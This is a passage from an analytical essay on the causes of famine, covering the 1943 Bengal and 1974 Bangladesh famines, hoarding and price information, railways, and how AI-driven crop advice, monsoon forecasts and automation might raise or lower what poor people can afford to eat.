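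Neither side's explanation fully fits the timing of the price rise. Bowbrick points out that living costs in Calcutta rose slightly less than in Bombay and Madras until the cyclone, and much faster afterwards. This suggests that the poor harvest raised prices more than the printing of money did. But the wholesale prices that Sen collected had already risen about 40 percent between December 1941 and September 1942, before the cyclone and after a good harvest. Wartime demand and fear of invasion probably started the rise, and the poor crop made it far worse.

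Land sales are another sign of a poor harvest, according to Ó Gráda, because even middling peasants, who should have gained from high prices, were selling. Bengalis made 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, and nearly 23 percent of families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land. Sen had noted another way a peasant could be ruined. Many sold too much of their rice just after the harvest, when the price already seemed high, and later had to buy some back for much more.

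Official figures show that output fell most in western Bengal, but nearly two thirds of the extra deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 occurred in the east. Ó Gráda compared 24 districts and found that the fall in farm output did not help predict the rise in the death rate. Death rates rose more in crowded districts and in those where fewer young people could read. The eastern districts normally needed rice from elsewhere, and when trade broke down they could not get it. Ó Gráda accepts that his result gives some support to the entitlement approach, even though he believes that the province as a whole was short of food.

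Climate records rule out drought as the cause of the 1943 Bengal famine. *Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (Mishra et al., 2019) reconstructed India's soil moisture over that period and linked every major famine except Bengal's, five of the six, to drought. This does not show that Bengal's harvest was good. Bengal's problem in late 1942 was too much water, and soil moisture alone cannot reveal crop disease, a ban on trade, or how much rice people had in store.

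A real shortage seems more likely than not. In October 1943 officials estimated the shortfall until the next harvest at 655,000 tons, and within days a rice trader persuaded them to raise the estimate to a million. Both figures were rough guesses, equal to about 7 and 10 percent of a normal year's consumption. Ó Gráda thinks Bengal might have coped with a shortfall of a million tons in peacetime. Sen's figures may be too optimistic, but his critics have not shown that the shortage was large enough to kill millions without the war and wartime decisions.

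### What would better data have changed?

Information travelled slowly in wartime Bengal. News of the cyclone took almost a fortnight to reach a senior minister, and the government withheld the full details until January for fear of helping the Japanese. According to Amery, local officials did not recognise the fungus's effect until about April. Modern satellite images, field samples and a good crop model could probably have narrowed the range of harvest estimates by the end of 1942, when the government of India was asking for ships.

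The war cabinet argued in July that the shortage came from hoarding and that imports would not solve it. Linlithgow had taken the discovery of 100,000 tons in large private stocks as a sign of how much rice was available. A reliable, trusted estimate of the crop would have made both claims harder to defend and weakened one excuse for refusing imports.

But warning of famine did not require knowing the size of the harvest. Records Sen collected from Birbhum show that a day's farm wage in November 1942 bought only 38 percent as much rice as in December 1941. Anyone following both wages and rice prices could have seen the danger eight months before the war cabinet met. District officers were reporting people without food in February, and Ó Gráda cites a senior food official who remembered colleagues predicting famine in March.

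None of this would have provided more ships. By September the minister for war transport was saying he had too few even for the military operations the cabinet had approved. General Auchinleck, who commanded the British forces in India, told London that food imports mattered at least as much as munitions, but the cabinet still refused. A more accurate forecast might have helped Amery and Auchinleck make their case, but by then the disagreement was mainly about priorities.

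Better figures could have done harm if the government had published them without acting on them. In February 1943 a Bengal minister announced that the province had produced 6.9 million tons of rice and needed 9.3 million. Prices jumped, and a Communist newspaper complained that he had encouraged hoarding. H. S. Suhrawardy, who took charge of food supplies that spring, insisted for months that Bengal had enough food. He later explained that talk of a shortage would only have increased panic. He was right that such talk could cause panic, but his reassurances also weakened the case for imports.

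Sen and Bowbrick draw opposite lessons from the official failure. Sen wrote that the government was roughly right about the total supply but "disastrously wrong in its theory of famines", because it assumed that people would not starve if the total was adequate. Bowbrick replies that officials caused the famine by believing, as Sen does, that there was enough food. The record partly supports both. Officials did judge the danger by comparing total supply with total need, as Sen says, and for much of the time they underestimated the gap, as Bowbrick says.

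Bowbrick advises assuming a shortage until someone has shown otherwise. Unneeded imports waste some money, but if the shortage is real and nobody has ordered imports, food cannot arrive in time. He recalls that in 1986 it took four months just to get rice from Thailand to Sierra Leone. If failing to import during a real shortage would do a hundred times as much harm as importing unneeded grain, importing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a shortage is above about 1 percent.

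London could therefore have justified sending grain without a precise estimate, as long as it valued Bengali lives highly enough against the military use of the ships. Sen would also have sent the grain. He defended food imports in his 1985 lecture, although Bowbrick claims that a diagnosis like Sen's leads to no imports. The lack of grain also held back relief. The Bengal government never declared a famine under its Famine Code, which would have obliged it to organise relief. The governor explained that he did not have the food for the rations.

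### The record beyond Bengal

Bengal fits a wider pattern in which political decisions turn hardship into mass death. Devereux counted adverse politics as a principal cause in 21 of 32 major famines of the twentieth century. Such a count depends on how the historian assigns causes. A famine can also have several causes, so food may have been short in some of those 21 cases too.

India's own history gives a cleaner comparison. Mishra and colleagues found that five major droughts there since 1870 did not lead to famine, three of them after independence in 1947. A severe drought therefore need not end in famine, though their soil data cannot explain why these five did not.

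The World Peace Foundation, the Tufts University research group where de Waal works, published the most recent long-run figures in *War Famines* (2026). The analysis covers great famines, defined as those that kill at least 100,000 people, since 1870. All recent great famines accompanied war, genocide or both, and the last country to suffer famine while not at war was North Korea in the 1990s. Since 1980, great famines have killed about as many people as the wars themselves.

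The group also found that a country stops being vulnerable to great famines from bad weather or economic shocks once its income reaches about $1,100 per person, in 2011 dollars. If that holds, the economic growth Amodei hopes for could end such famines in the poorest countries. But the threshold is a historical pattern, and income may not be the only cause, because countries that grow richer often also get better roads and stronger governments. War can also push a country back below the threshold, and the group gives Syria and Yemen as examples.

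Only about one war in ten produces a great famine. The World Peace Foundation records no mass starvation in the Korean and Vietnam wars or the recent war in Ukraine, despite enormous numbers of battle deaths. War therefore raises the risk of famine but is not enough to cause one, and much must depend on how armies treat civilians and their food. Wars also create scarcity directly when farmers flee their fields and traders stop travelling, so a famine can be man-made and still involve a real local shortage of food.

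The hunger described in the latest warnings has the same mixture of causes. In November 2026 two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Food Programme, listed 16 hotspots where they expected hunger to worsen by May 2027, up from 13 in June. *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) reported that armed conflict was driving hunger in 12 of the 16. The agencies considered the danger gravest in Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen, where they named conflict, displacement, economic hardship and extreme weather as causes. Aid to those five countries fell by two thirds between 2022 and 2025, and the cuts have also damaged the collection of hunger data, which any forecasting system would need.

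Weather and war both contribute to hunger in Somalia. According to the IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026), nearly 5.1 million people there faced high levels of acute food insecurity between July and September, about 50% more than a year earlier. The causes included drought, erratic rain, insecurity and high food prices, and aid was falling. The IPC expected nearly 26,000 displaced people in the town of Baidoa to be in Phase 5 by the end of the year. It warned of Famine among the displaced there if El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that alters rainfall, brought severe floods. Drought-tolerant seeds could help some Somali farmers, but people who have fled their land have nowhere to plant them.

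### How far does "rather than scarcity" hold?

The claim that famines come from entitlement failure rather than scarcity is too strong as a general rule, and neither Osmani nor Sen held it. In his 2011 reply to Tauger, Sen said that falls in food supply had been extremely important in Ethiopia and the Sahel in the 1970s. Better yields could have prevented some of that hunger.

Whether food is scarce also depends on the area measured. Bowbrick remarks that every famine becomes a problem of distribution if the area is wide enough, because the world could feed itself. In June 1943 rice in Sind cost about a fifth of its price in eastern Bengal, and Australia had wheat. Bengal was probably short by up to a tenth of its normal needs. The shortage was worse in its eastern districts, where a farm labourer could afford only a fraction of his usual rice. A larger winter crop would have saved many lives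 in 1943 by lowering the price. Wheat shipped from Australia or an open border with Bihar would have done the same without anyone growing more food.

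## Would AI raise or lower what poor people can buy?

A farm labourer in Bengal in 1943 went hungry because a day's pay bought too little rice. Cheaper rice or better pay could have saved him. AI could make food cheaper by increasing harvests and raise wages by making economies grow, but it could also lower wages by doing the work poor people are paid to do. These changes would take years, so they would affect how many people the next drought or war can push into famine but do little for anyone already starving.

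### Better seeds and farm advice

Pests and diseases destroy as much as 40 percent of harvests each year, according to CSIS, so hardier crops could add a great deal of food. But Koo writes in *Why crop breeding is entering an era of collaboration with AI* that a new variety can take more than a decade to release, and that breeders spend much of that time measuring plants. CGIAR, a network of public research centres, began testing plant-scanning robots around 2022. Some of the technologies it tried cost too much and others did not suit local conditions, but Koo expects software that measures a plant's traits from photographs to reach breeders soon. This would shorten the measuring, but the plants would still need whole seasons to grow, and farmers would then have to find, afford and trust the seed.

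Farming advice can spread faster than seed. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) studied a digital service that gave farming tips to millions of people in eastern India, in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*. They randomised when 13,675 rice farmers got access to it. Yields rose only modestly on average, but where certain kinds of bad weather struck, harvests rose by up to 9 percent and severe crop losses fell by up to 21 percent. The gains in bad weather matter more for famine than the average does, because that is when farmers who eat what they grow are in most danger.

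The service did not depend on AI, but AI could make such advice cheaper and more personal. Indian farmers with basic smartphones can already ask AI tools about pests, weather and markets in their own languages, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). Use is still light. The Indian government's chatbot for farmers handles just over 8,000 questions a day, the government's Press Information Bureau reports. India's farm census of 2015–16 counted more than 140 million holdings, so the chatbot gets about one question a year for every 50 farms.

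### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Roughly half of India's cultivated land depends on rain alone, according to *When the rains miss Ashar* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026). A farmer who sows after the first showers can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, and one who waits too long shortens the growing season. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages giving the chances that the monsoon would start locally in each of the coming weeks.

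Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, explain how they built the forecasts. They counted the monsoon as started at the first five-day wet spell that no ten-day dry spell followed within a month. They then set a demanding test, which was that a forecast had to beat what a sensible farmer could work out without it. By late June, for example, a farmer knows whether the rains have come. If they haven't, the chance that they will start next week is

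P(start next week, given no start yet) = P(start next week) / P(start after today).

In one region, historical records alone gave a 9 percent chance that the rains would start in the week after 26 June. If a farmer could see that they had not started by that date, the chance was 42 percent. These figures imply that the rains start after 26 June in about one year in five.

AI weather models alone failed this test for forecasts more than a week ahead. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) had compared six of these models. Aitken and colleagues combined two of the best, from Google and from Europe's main weather centre, with the farmer's reasoning and more than a century of rain-gauge records. The combination passed the test, and its errors one week ahead (the squared gaps between the forecast chances and what happened) were about 15 percent smaller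 than the sensible farmer's. This advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted for four weeks.

The 2025 season was a useful test of the forecasts because the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the dry period well, but they were coarse, each covering a square of land about 200 kilometres across. In seven squares, the rains began before any message went out.

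Officials later telephoned farmers in two of the states, Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. Between 31 and 52 percent said they had changed their planting decisions, mainly about when to sow or how to prepare the land. That is a high response to a text message, but the survey does not show whether anyone harvested or ate more as a result.

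The best evidence on eating comes from an earlier field experiment with a different forecast. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, studied about five farmers in each of 250 villages in the southern state of Telangana. They randomly chose 100 villages to get a monsoon forecast from Germany's Potsdam Institute about 40 days ahead, 50 to get an offer of crop insurance and 100 to get neither.

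The forecast of an average monsoon was good news for farmers who had expected the rains later, and they planted 21 percent more land, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. It was bad news for those who had expected the rains earlier, and they planted 22 percent less. Flooding in July made the effect on profits unclear, but food consumption per person was 7 percent higher in the forecast villages, a gain of about 93 cents a month on $13.22. That result is barely statistically significant, but the forecast cost very little to provide.

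The experiment took place in a year with an average monsoon, so it cannot show how much a drought forecast would help. Such a forecast might also hurt farm labourers. A farmer who plants a fifth less land after a bad forecast saves money on seed but also hires fewer labourers, so some would lose pay before the drought began.

Governments and donors are expanding the idea anyway. In May 2026 India's weather office launched its own AI forecast of the monsoon's local arrival, covering 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) up to four weeks ahead, as Mukherjee (2026) reported in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*. The monsoon's arrival is still hard to predict. That season, the office's separate forecast for Kerala, on the south-west coast, predicted that the monsoon would arrive on 26 May, but it arrived on 4 June.

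In September the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, committed $60 million to bring weather and crop-disease forecasts to 100 million small farmers in Asia and East Africa within three years. Its *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) cites the Telangana experiment in support. The commitment comes to 60 cents a farmer, which would be excellent value if the gain in food matched Telangana's. The gain may be smaller, because the Telangana researchers delivered the forecast in person, with help from an organisation that farmers respected.

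### Who gains from a bigger harvest?

If these tools work and the harvest grows, the effect on a household's hunger depends on whether it buys more food than it sells. Net buyers gain when food gets cheaper. They include labourers, fishermen, townspeople and the many small farmers who run out of their own grain before the next harvest.

Farmers who sell their crops can lose income when harvests grow. People don't eat much more when food is cheap, so a larger harvest can lower the price by a greater percentage than the harvest grew. If farmers with new seed harvest 10 percent more and the price falls by 20 percent, a farmer who sells the whole crop earns 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 of his former income, and a neighbour without the seed earns 0.80. Farmers lose less where they can sell into a large outside market, because the price barely changes, but local buyers then gain little.

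In Ethiopia, an extreme case, good harvests in 2000 and 2001 made the price of maize collapse, as the journalists Roger Thurow and Scott Kilman describe in *Enough* (2009). Many farmers responded by planting less or using less fertiliser. Drought followed in 2002, and by the next year about 13 million people needed food aid. Better storage and roads would have let farmers keep the surplus for the bad year or sell it elsewhere, but without them the higher yields made the next shortage worse.

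Poor roads also keep cheap food out. Where lorries can't get through, the price of food depends on what local people have grown, and a record harvest 500 kilometres away doesn't lower it. People in such places are often the most exposed to famine, and they need either a road or higher yields on their own land.

The Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding seeds, fertiliser and irrigation from the 1960s, is the best guide to what a large rise in yields can do. In *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution* (2003), Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated that without the new crop varieties, food prices in 2000 would have been 35 to 66 percent higher and people in developing countries would have eaten 13 to 14 percent fewer calories. That is a large benefit to people who buy their food. India had depended on American wheat during the droughts of the mid-1960s, and larger harvests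 also let it build up its own grain reserves.

The Green Revolution did less for people who lost their incomes. By Sen's figures, Bangladesh had more food per head in 1974 than in any other year between 1971 and 1976, yet famine struck that year after floods put farm labourers out of work and rice prices soared. The gains also came late to sub-Saharan Africa, where many farmers grow sorghum, millet and cassava, because the early successes were in wheat and rice. A second Green Revolution led by AI could reach these neglected crops sooner if cheaper research made breeding them worthwhile.

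### Why richer countries at peace rarely have famines

Economic growth could protect people more widely than higher yields would. Household budgets explain the World Peace Foundation's income threshold for great famines, about $1,100 a person. A family that spends 70 percent of its income on food cannot keep eating the same amount if the price doubles, because it would need 140 percent of its income. A family that spends 20 percent would need 40 percent, and could manage by cutting other spending. Richer families also have savings, and more of them have jobs that do not depend on local rain.

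Growth also makes it easier for governments to pay for relief. In a country with an average income of $1,000, a government that collects a tenth of income has $100 per resident. Supporting one resident in ten through a bad year, at $200 each, would cost $20 per resident, or a fifth of revenue. If average income rose to $5,000 and the government collected a fifth of it, the same programme would take 2 percent of revenue.

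Even a poor government can prevent famine if it acts. In 1972 and 1973, drought devastated harvests in the Indian state of Maharashtra. *Famine Prevention in India*, by the economist Jean Drèze (1990), describes how the state government gave people who had lost their livelihoods paid work building roads and digging wells. At the peak, it employed nearly 5 million people. Their wages let them buy grain, some of which traders brought in from other states, and there was no famine. India was still very poor, so the state's response probably mattered more than household income.

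High average income without such a state gives much weaker protection. Oil brought South Sudan an average income of roughly $1,500 a person at independence in 2011, but little of the money reached its villages. Civil war was the main cause of the famine there in 2017, so the case does not isolate the effect of income, but it shows that a country can have a respectable average income while most people own nothing that would feed them in a crisis.

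The same distinction applies to growth from AI. If it resembled East Asia's, in which factories hired millions of people from the countryside, it would raise both wages and tax revenue. Growth of 20 percent a year, as in Amodei's hopeful scenario, would then lift many countries out of danger within a decade. If it resembled an oil boom, the income would go to the machines' owners, and the poor would gain only if a government taxed that income and spent the money on them.

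### When labour becomes cheaper faster than food

AI could also make the poor poorer. A landless labourer has little to sell but his work, and if machines can do that work for less, he loses entitlement to food even while the country produces more of it.

Bengal may offer a small precedent. In the decades before 1943, powered mills took over much of the rice husking that village women had done by hand and foot. In Mahalanobis's survey, families who lived by husking were the most likely to become destitute in the four years before the famine. The survey cannot show that the mills caused this, and these women may have been poor for other reasons, such as widowhood. But cheaper husking would have done little to help a woman who had earned her living from it.

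The table follows an invented day labourer who spends everything he earns on rice, and whose household needs 10 kilograms a week to survive.

| | Weekly earnings | Cash transfer | Price of rice per kg | Rice he can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 coins | none | 1.00 | 12 kg |
| Cheaper food | 12 coins | none | 0.75 | 16 kg |
| Higher wages | 18 coins | none | 1.20 | 15 kg |
| Falling wages, no transfer | 7.2 coins | none | 0.80 | 9 kg |
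| Falling wages, with transfer | 7.2 coins | 2.4 coins | 0.80 | 12 kg |

In the higher-wage case, the labourer's earnings rise by half. Other people also earn more and spend some of it on food, which raises the price of rice by 20 percent, but he can still buy more than before. In the cases with falling wages, AI cuts the price of rice by a fifth and his earnings by two fifths. He can then buy only 9 kilograms, less than the 10 he needs, so he starves even though rice is cheaper. A transfer of 0.8 coins would bring him up to 10 kilograms, and 2.4 coins, half of what he lost in wages, would restore his original 12. If he had lost his job altogether, he could not buy any rice without a transfer, even at the lower price.

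In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021) explain how AI could reduce what whole countries can buy. Poor countries have mostly grown by selling their abundant cheap labour and raw materials. AI may reduce the need for both, so the rest of the world would pay less for what these countries sell. Meanwhile, the profits could go to a few firms in rich countries. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that this would reverse half a century of gains from trade.

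Garment factories in Bangladesh employ about 4 million people, many of them women from the countryside who send money home. If robots let clothing brands sew near their customers instead, families would lose that money. Some of the workers would return to their villages and compete for farm work, which would lower farm wages even if no farm work were automated. Bangladesh would also earn less foreign currency, which would make imported food more expensive.

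Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. Marius Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, found that Mexican districts whose exports competed with robots in American factories lost jobs as a result. Those robots do a narrow range of tasks. Machines run by more capable AI could compete for many more kinds of work, but only if they cost less than a worker who earns a few dollars a day.

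Labour's share of income has fallen, which fits the pessimistic story but doesn't prove it. The International Labour Organization estimated in its September 2024 *World Employment and Social Outlook* update that workers' share of world income had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004. Most of the fall came before today's AI models existed. In the United States, the government's measure of labour's share of business output fell to about 54 percent in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947.

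Workers can earn more even if their share of output falls. If output per worker doubles while labour's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, average pay rises by half. This is reassuring for workers in a country where AI makes output grow quickly, but less so for a labourer in Bihar or Malawi if the growth happens in California. He could lose customers without any increase in output around him.

Evidence from rich countries applies badly to the rural poor for other reasons too. Many of them work their own land, so they have no wage for an employer to cut, and much of their work is physical. Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2024) judged in *Gen-AI* that AI could substantially affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies but only 26 percent in low-income countries. This lower exposure should delay the direct effect on farm workers, but it protects them less against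 lost exports or a fall in the money that relatives send home. Better robots would weaken the protection further.

Over the next few years, cheaper food and better farm advice seem more likely to affect a rural labourer than competition from machines. The risk to wages may be greater in the longer term, and whether lower wages lead to hunger will depend largely on transfers. AI would make transfers cheaper to provide by lowering the price of food. But the labourer's government would have to fund them while the country's exports and tax revenue were shrinking, and Korinek and Stiglitz note that it has no power to tax those who gain from AI abroad.

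## Could better information stop food prices from running away?

Harvests and wages usually change over years, but the price of rice can double in a few months. People who own rice decide whether to sell it now or keep it based on what they think it will sell for later. If enough owners expect scarcity and keep their rice, the price rises before the scarcity arrives, and sometimes it never does. Better information might therefore prevent some hunger without adding any food.

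### How fear of a bad harvest raises today's price

Suppose a district has 100 tonnes of rice to last until the next harvest, which normally brings in another 100. If people eat q tonnes in one of these two periods, rice costs 5 − q/25 coins a kilogram, so 100 tonnes sell at 1 coin. Traders can carry rice from the first period into the second at no cost. They gain by holding it back as long as they expect a higher price after the harvest, so they stop when the two prices are equal. If they expect a harvest of H tonnes, they store (100 − H)/2 tonnes, and

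price now = 3 − H/50.

Only the expected harvest appears in this formula. The table adds a labourer who earns 12 coins a week and needs 10 kilograms of rice to survive.

| Expected harvest | Actual harvest | Rice stored | Price now | Price later | Labourer buys now | Labourer buys later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 t | 100 t | 0 t | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12 kg | 12 kg |
| 95 t | 95 t | 2.5 t | 1.1 | 1.1 | 10.9 kg | 10.9 kg |
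| 100 t | 60 t | 0 t | 1.0 | 2.6 | 12 kg | 4.6 kg |
| 60 t | 60 t | 20 t | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.7 kg | 6.7 kg |
| 60 t | 95 t | 20 t | 1.8 | 0.4 | 6.7 kg | 30 kg |

Storage helps when the harvest really is going to fail. If traders foresee a harvest of 60 tonnes, they spread the loss over both periods, and the labourer never gets as little as 4.6 kilograms. He still needs help, but less at the worst moment.

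The last row shows a false alarm. The district has 195 tonnes over the two periods, only 2.5 percent less than usual, but traders keep 20 tonnes off the market when people most need it. They then have to sell this rice on top of a nearly normal harvest, at less than a quarter of the earlier price. The traders lose money. At the new price the labourer could have bought 30 kilograms a week, but he has already died.

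### Bangladesh in 1974

Something like this false alarm happened in Bangladesh in 1974. The Brahmaputra flooded repeatedly between late June and September, washing away part of the summer rice crop and then the seedlings for the winter crop, which would have been harvested from November. In figures Sen collected, the average retail price of coarse rice rose 78 percent between July and October. By December it had fallen by a quarter, and in Rangpur, one of the hardest-hit districts, rice was cheaper than before the worst of the floods.

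The floods also destroyed jobs. According to records from one village, people normally did about nine times as much farm work in early summer as in early autumn, so labourers lost the earnings that should have carried them through the slack months. Wages also failed to keep up with prices, and in October a day's rural wage bought 45 percent less rice than a year earlier. In Mymensingh district, where wages fell, it bought 70 percent less than in June.

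The government opened nearly 6,000 kitchens, which at one stage fed 4.35 million people a day. The official death toll was 26,000, but the economist Mohiuddin Alamgir estimated around a million extra deaths by January 1975. In the villages his institute surveyed, labourers died at more than twice the rate of farmers between August and October.

Rice output for 1974 was 13 percent higher than for 1973, and it also rose in the three districts where the institute judged the famine worst. These totals include the winter crop that farmers had cut before the floods. Sen notes that 1974 becomes a poor year if one counts the following winter's crop instead. Nobody could have eaten that crop in September, but if people expected it to fail, the price of the rice already available could still rise.

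*The Performance of Rice Markets in Bangladesh during the 1974 Famine* (1985), by the economist Martin Ravallion, began a series of studies of whether that expectation was reasonable. Traders who use information well still guess too high or too low, but not in a pattern they could have predicted from the newspapers. Ravallion compared rice prices with newspaper reports of flood damage. Prices rose when the reports came out, and by more than later prices justified. The next winter's harvest was less than 5 percent below the previous one, which had been unusually large. In his survey *Famines and Economics* (1996), he concluded that excessive hoarding was the main reason prices rose so steeply before the harvest, and that there was enough rice to avoid famine if people had spread it better over the year.

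The test has weaknesses. Ravallion had no reliable figures for private stocks in 1974 and no record of what traders expected, so he inferred both from prices. He also had only one famine to study. If traders had reason to fear a one-in-four chance of a ruined crop, holding extra rice was sensible, but would look like an overreaction in any year when the crop survived. However, all the Bangladeshi rice traders in a separate survey tended to overestimate price changes, which supports his reading.

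Hoarding does not explain the whole rise. The price of rice rose about 70 percent between December 1973 and April 1974, before the floods. *Professor Amartya Sen and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine* (1999) traces the start of the famine to general inflation from 1972, which pushed many rural families into poverty before the floods put them out of work. As in wartime Bengal, wage earners were already worse off by the time the harvest was in doubt.

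### The American grain that came too late

Traders also had to guess how much grain the government could import. Bangladesh was short of dollars and had to cancel two orders from American grain companies. It had been receiving food aid from the United States, but American law barred such aid to countries that traded with Cuba, and Bangladesh was selling jute there. According to Sen's sources, the American ambassador asked Bangladesh in September to stop these exports. Bangladesh gave in, but by the time American food shipments resumed, the autumn famine was largely over.

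Grain imports in September and October came to 105,000 tons, compared with 550,000 in the same months of 1973. The difference would have fed the country for about 13 days. Ravallion thinks the threats to aid, which he dates from early 1974, did further harm by helping convince people who had rice that the government would be unable to hold prices down.

In the invented district, a government announcement of imports can lower food prices before any ship arrives, but only if traders believe it. Suppose they expect a harvest of 60 tonnes and trust the government to import another 35 by then. They plan for 95 tonnes, and today's price falls from 1.8 coins to 1.1. If they don't trust the government, the price stays at 1.8.

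### Mobile phones in Niger

Traders can move grain between places as well as between seasons, but to move it between places they need to know prices elsewhere. In Niger, grain markets meet once a week, and traders used to travel long distances to learn the price of millet. Mobile phone coverage spread between 2001 and 2006, reaching different markets at different times. In *Information from markets near and far*, Aker (2010) used these differences in timing to estimate how phones affected price gaps between markets.

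Jenny Aker, an economist at Tufts University, found that phones reduced these gaps by 10 to 16 percent, and by more where transport between the markets was expensive. The French development bank Proparco reports that phone coverage was associated with 12 percent less variation in prices over the year. These are good results for a technology that people wanted anyway. But if a bag costs 100 coins in one town and 130 in another, a 10 to 16 percent reduction would narrow the gap from 30 coins to between 25 and 27. Even if the price fell in the expensive town and stayed the same in the other, buyers in the expensive town would save only 2 to 4 percent.

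Most of the gap remained because traders still had to use poor roads and pay for lorries. Few rural people had coverage in the early years, so phones at first helped traders more than farmers. Niger still had a severe hunger crisis in 2005, while the network was spreading. Aker's result shows that lack of information was one cause of high prices in remote markets, but probably not the largest.

### Railways in colonial India

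Railways made a much bigger difference, because they cut the cost of moving the grain itself. Burgess and Donaldson (2010), in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks*, studied 125 districts of British India between 1875 and 1919. They used a history of Indian famines to score each district in each year from 0 (no shortage) to 3 (severe famine). They then estimated how strongly rainfall affected the score before and after a railway reached the district:

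famine severity = district effect + year effect + a × rain + b × railway + c × (rain × railway).

The district effect covers lasting differences between districts, and the year effect covers anything that affected them all in the same year. On the model's scale, a was −2.22 for each metre of rain, so drier years brought worse famine. The estimate of c was +1.86, so in a district with a railway the effect of rain was −2.22 + 1.86 = −0.36, about a sixth of its size without one. The result barely changed when the model allowed the effect of rain to vary over time for other reasons.

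Burgess and Donaldson (2012), in *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility*, found that poor rains sharply raised a district's food prices before the railway arrived but hardly did afterwards. Death rates also stopped varying with rainfall. Deaths from causes that famine should not affect, such as accidents, had never varied with it, which suggests that rainfall had affected death rates through food. One observer of the time also attributed the steadier prices to people knowing that trains could bring more grain within days. That knowledge would have made hoarding less attractive, much as a trusted promise of imports would.

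The railway did have a drawback for farmers, who could no longer sell half a crop at a higher price because grain from elsewhere kept the price down. Money incomes therefore depended more on the rain than before, although incomes measured in food became steadier. Some of the benefit attributed to railways in this comparison may also have come from the work of relief officials, who could reach a district more easily by train.

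Gandhi argued the opposite, that railways made famine more frequent because people sold their grain and the trains took it to the markets with the highest prices. Sourabh and Myllyntaus (2015), in *Famines in Late Nineteenth-Century India*, likewise write that railways carried grain to coastal cities for export instead of relieving the regions that were starving. Sweeney, in *Indian Railways and Famine 1875-1914*, also doubts that the enormous investment in railways did much against famine.

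Gandhi's mechanism is real. Suppose grain costs 2 coins in a village and 3 at the port, and sending it by train costs half a coin. Traders will send grain to the port. If the village's crop fails and the local price rises to 4, they will send grain to the village instead. But if the villagers have lost their wages as well as their crop, they can't bid the price up to 4, and grain may keep leaving while they starve. This is the danger in what Sen called a slump famine, and traders would bring grain back only if the villagers had money to buy it.

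The findings on deaths suggest that railways in India usually protected people more than they harmed them by drawing grain away. Ravallion reached a similar view of the years around 1900, when trade steadied food consumption even though India was a net exporter of grain. Some places may still have been worse off, though. Donaldson (2009), in *Railroads, economic development and famine prevention*, found that railways reduced incomes in neighbouring regions that had no line of their own. If trains drew grain out of those regions, comparing connected and unconnected districts would overstate how much the railway protected people.

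### What AI adds to price monitoring

Many poor countries still have patchy information about food prices. Surveyors visit a limited number of markets, and they often stop when fighting or floods make travel dangerous. The World Bank fills some of the gaps with machine learning, using a method from Andree's *Estimating Food Price Inflation from Partial Surveys*. If nobody has recorded the price of maize in a town this month, the model estimates it from maize prices in nearby markets and the prices of related foods. The World Bank updates the data weekly and says the estimates are often about as accurate as direct measurement.

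This could help an aid agency notice a local price rise weeks earlier. The method probably works worst when a crisis suddenly cuts a town off. If maize in the town has usually cost 5 percent more than in the next one, the model can learn that pattern from years of records. But if a new roadblock between the towns tripled one price and left the other unchanged, the model's estimate would be badly wrong until somebody managed to report a real price.

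Private stocks are harder to observe than prices. Timmer, who studies rice markets, points out that households and small firms hold much of the world's rice between harvests, and that these largely unobserved stocks strongly affect short-term prices. Satellites can help estimate a crop in the field, but they can't measure grain stored indoors. An AI system could infer hoarding from sales and prices, but with much the same uncertainty that Ravallion faced.

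### Would a forecast calm hoarding or start it?

The effect of a trusted harvest forecast depends on what people believed before it. If traders fear a harvest of 60 tonnes and then see a correct forecast of 95 tonnes, the price in the invented district falls from 1.8 coins to 1.1 and the labourer can afford to eat. A forecast like this might have saved many lives in Bangladesh, where the damage to the winter crop was much smaller than the price implied.

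If traders expect a normal harvest and then see a correct forecast of 60 tonnes, the price rises from 1.0 to 1.8 at once. The labourer drops below 10 kilograms a week months earlier than he would have without the forecast. The early rise saves rice for later and gives importers a reason to order more, so the district as a whole may be better off. But the labourer needs another 6 coins a week from the day of the forecast, and a government that publishes it without paying him makes him go hungry sooner.

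Accurate information may also fail to stop a panic. *Speculative Price Bubbles in the Rice Market and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine* (2000) argues that expectations can be self-fulfilling in a market like Bangladesh's, even if traders use all the information they have. A trader who knows the harvest is fine may still hold rice because he expects others to keep buying. A good crop forecast could correct the mistake Ravallion's traders made, but in a bubble, a published forecast of rising prices could make matters worse by giving everyone the same reason to hold on. AI would add to this risk if most traders relied on the same few models, because one error could mislead them all at once.

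In 2008 even American shoppers hoarded rice, although they had excellent information and no prospect of going hungry. India had restricted exports the previous autumn, and world prices soared. Hong, de Paula and Singh found that households expected high prices to keep rising, that hoarding spread from one household to another, and that many households bought rice only during the bubble. The panic eased in June, after an agreement that allowed Japan to sell some of its rice abroad. Other supplies were improving too, so the agreement may not have been the only cause, but it gave people reason to expect more rice.

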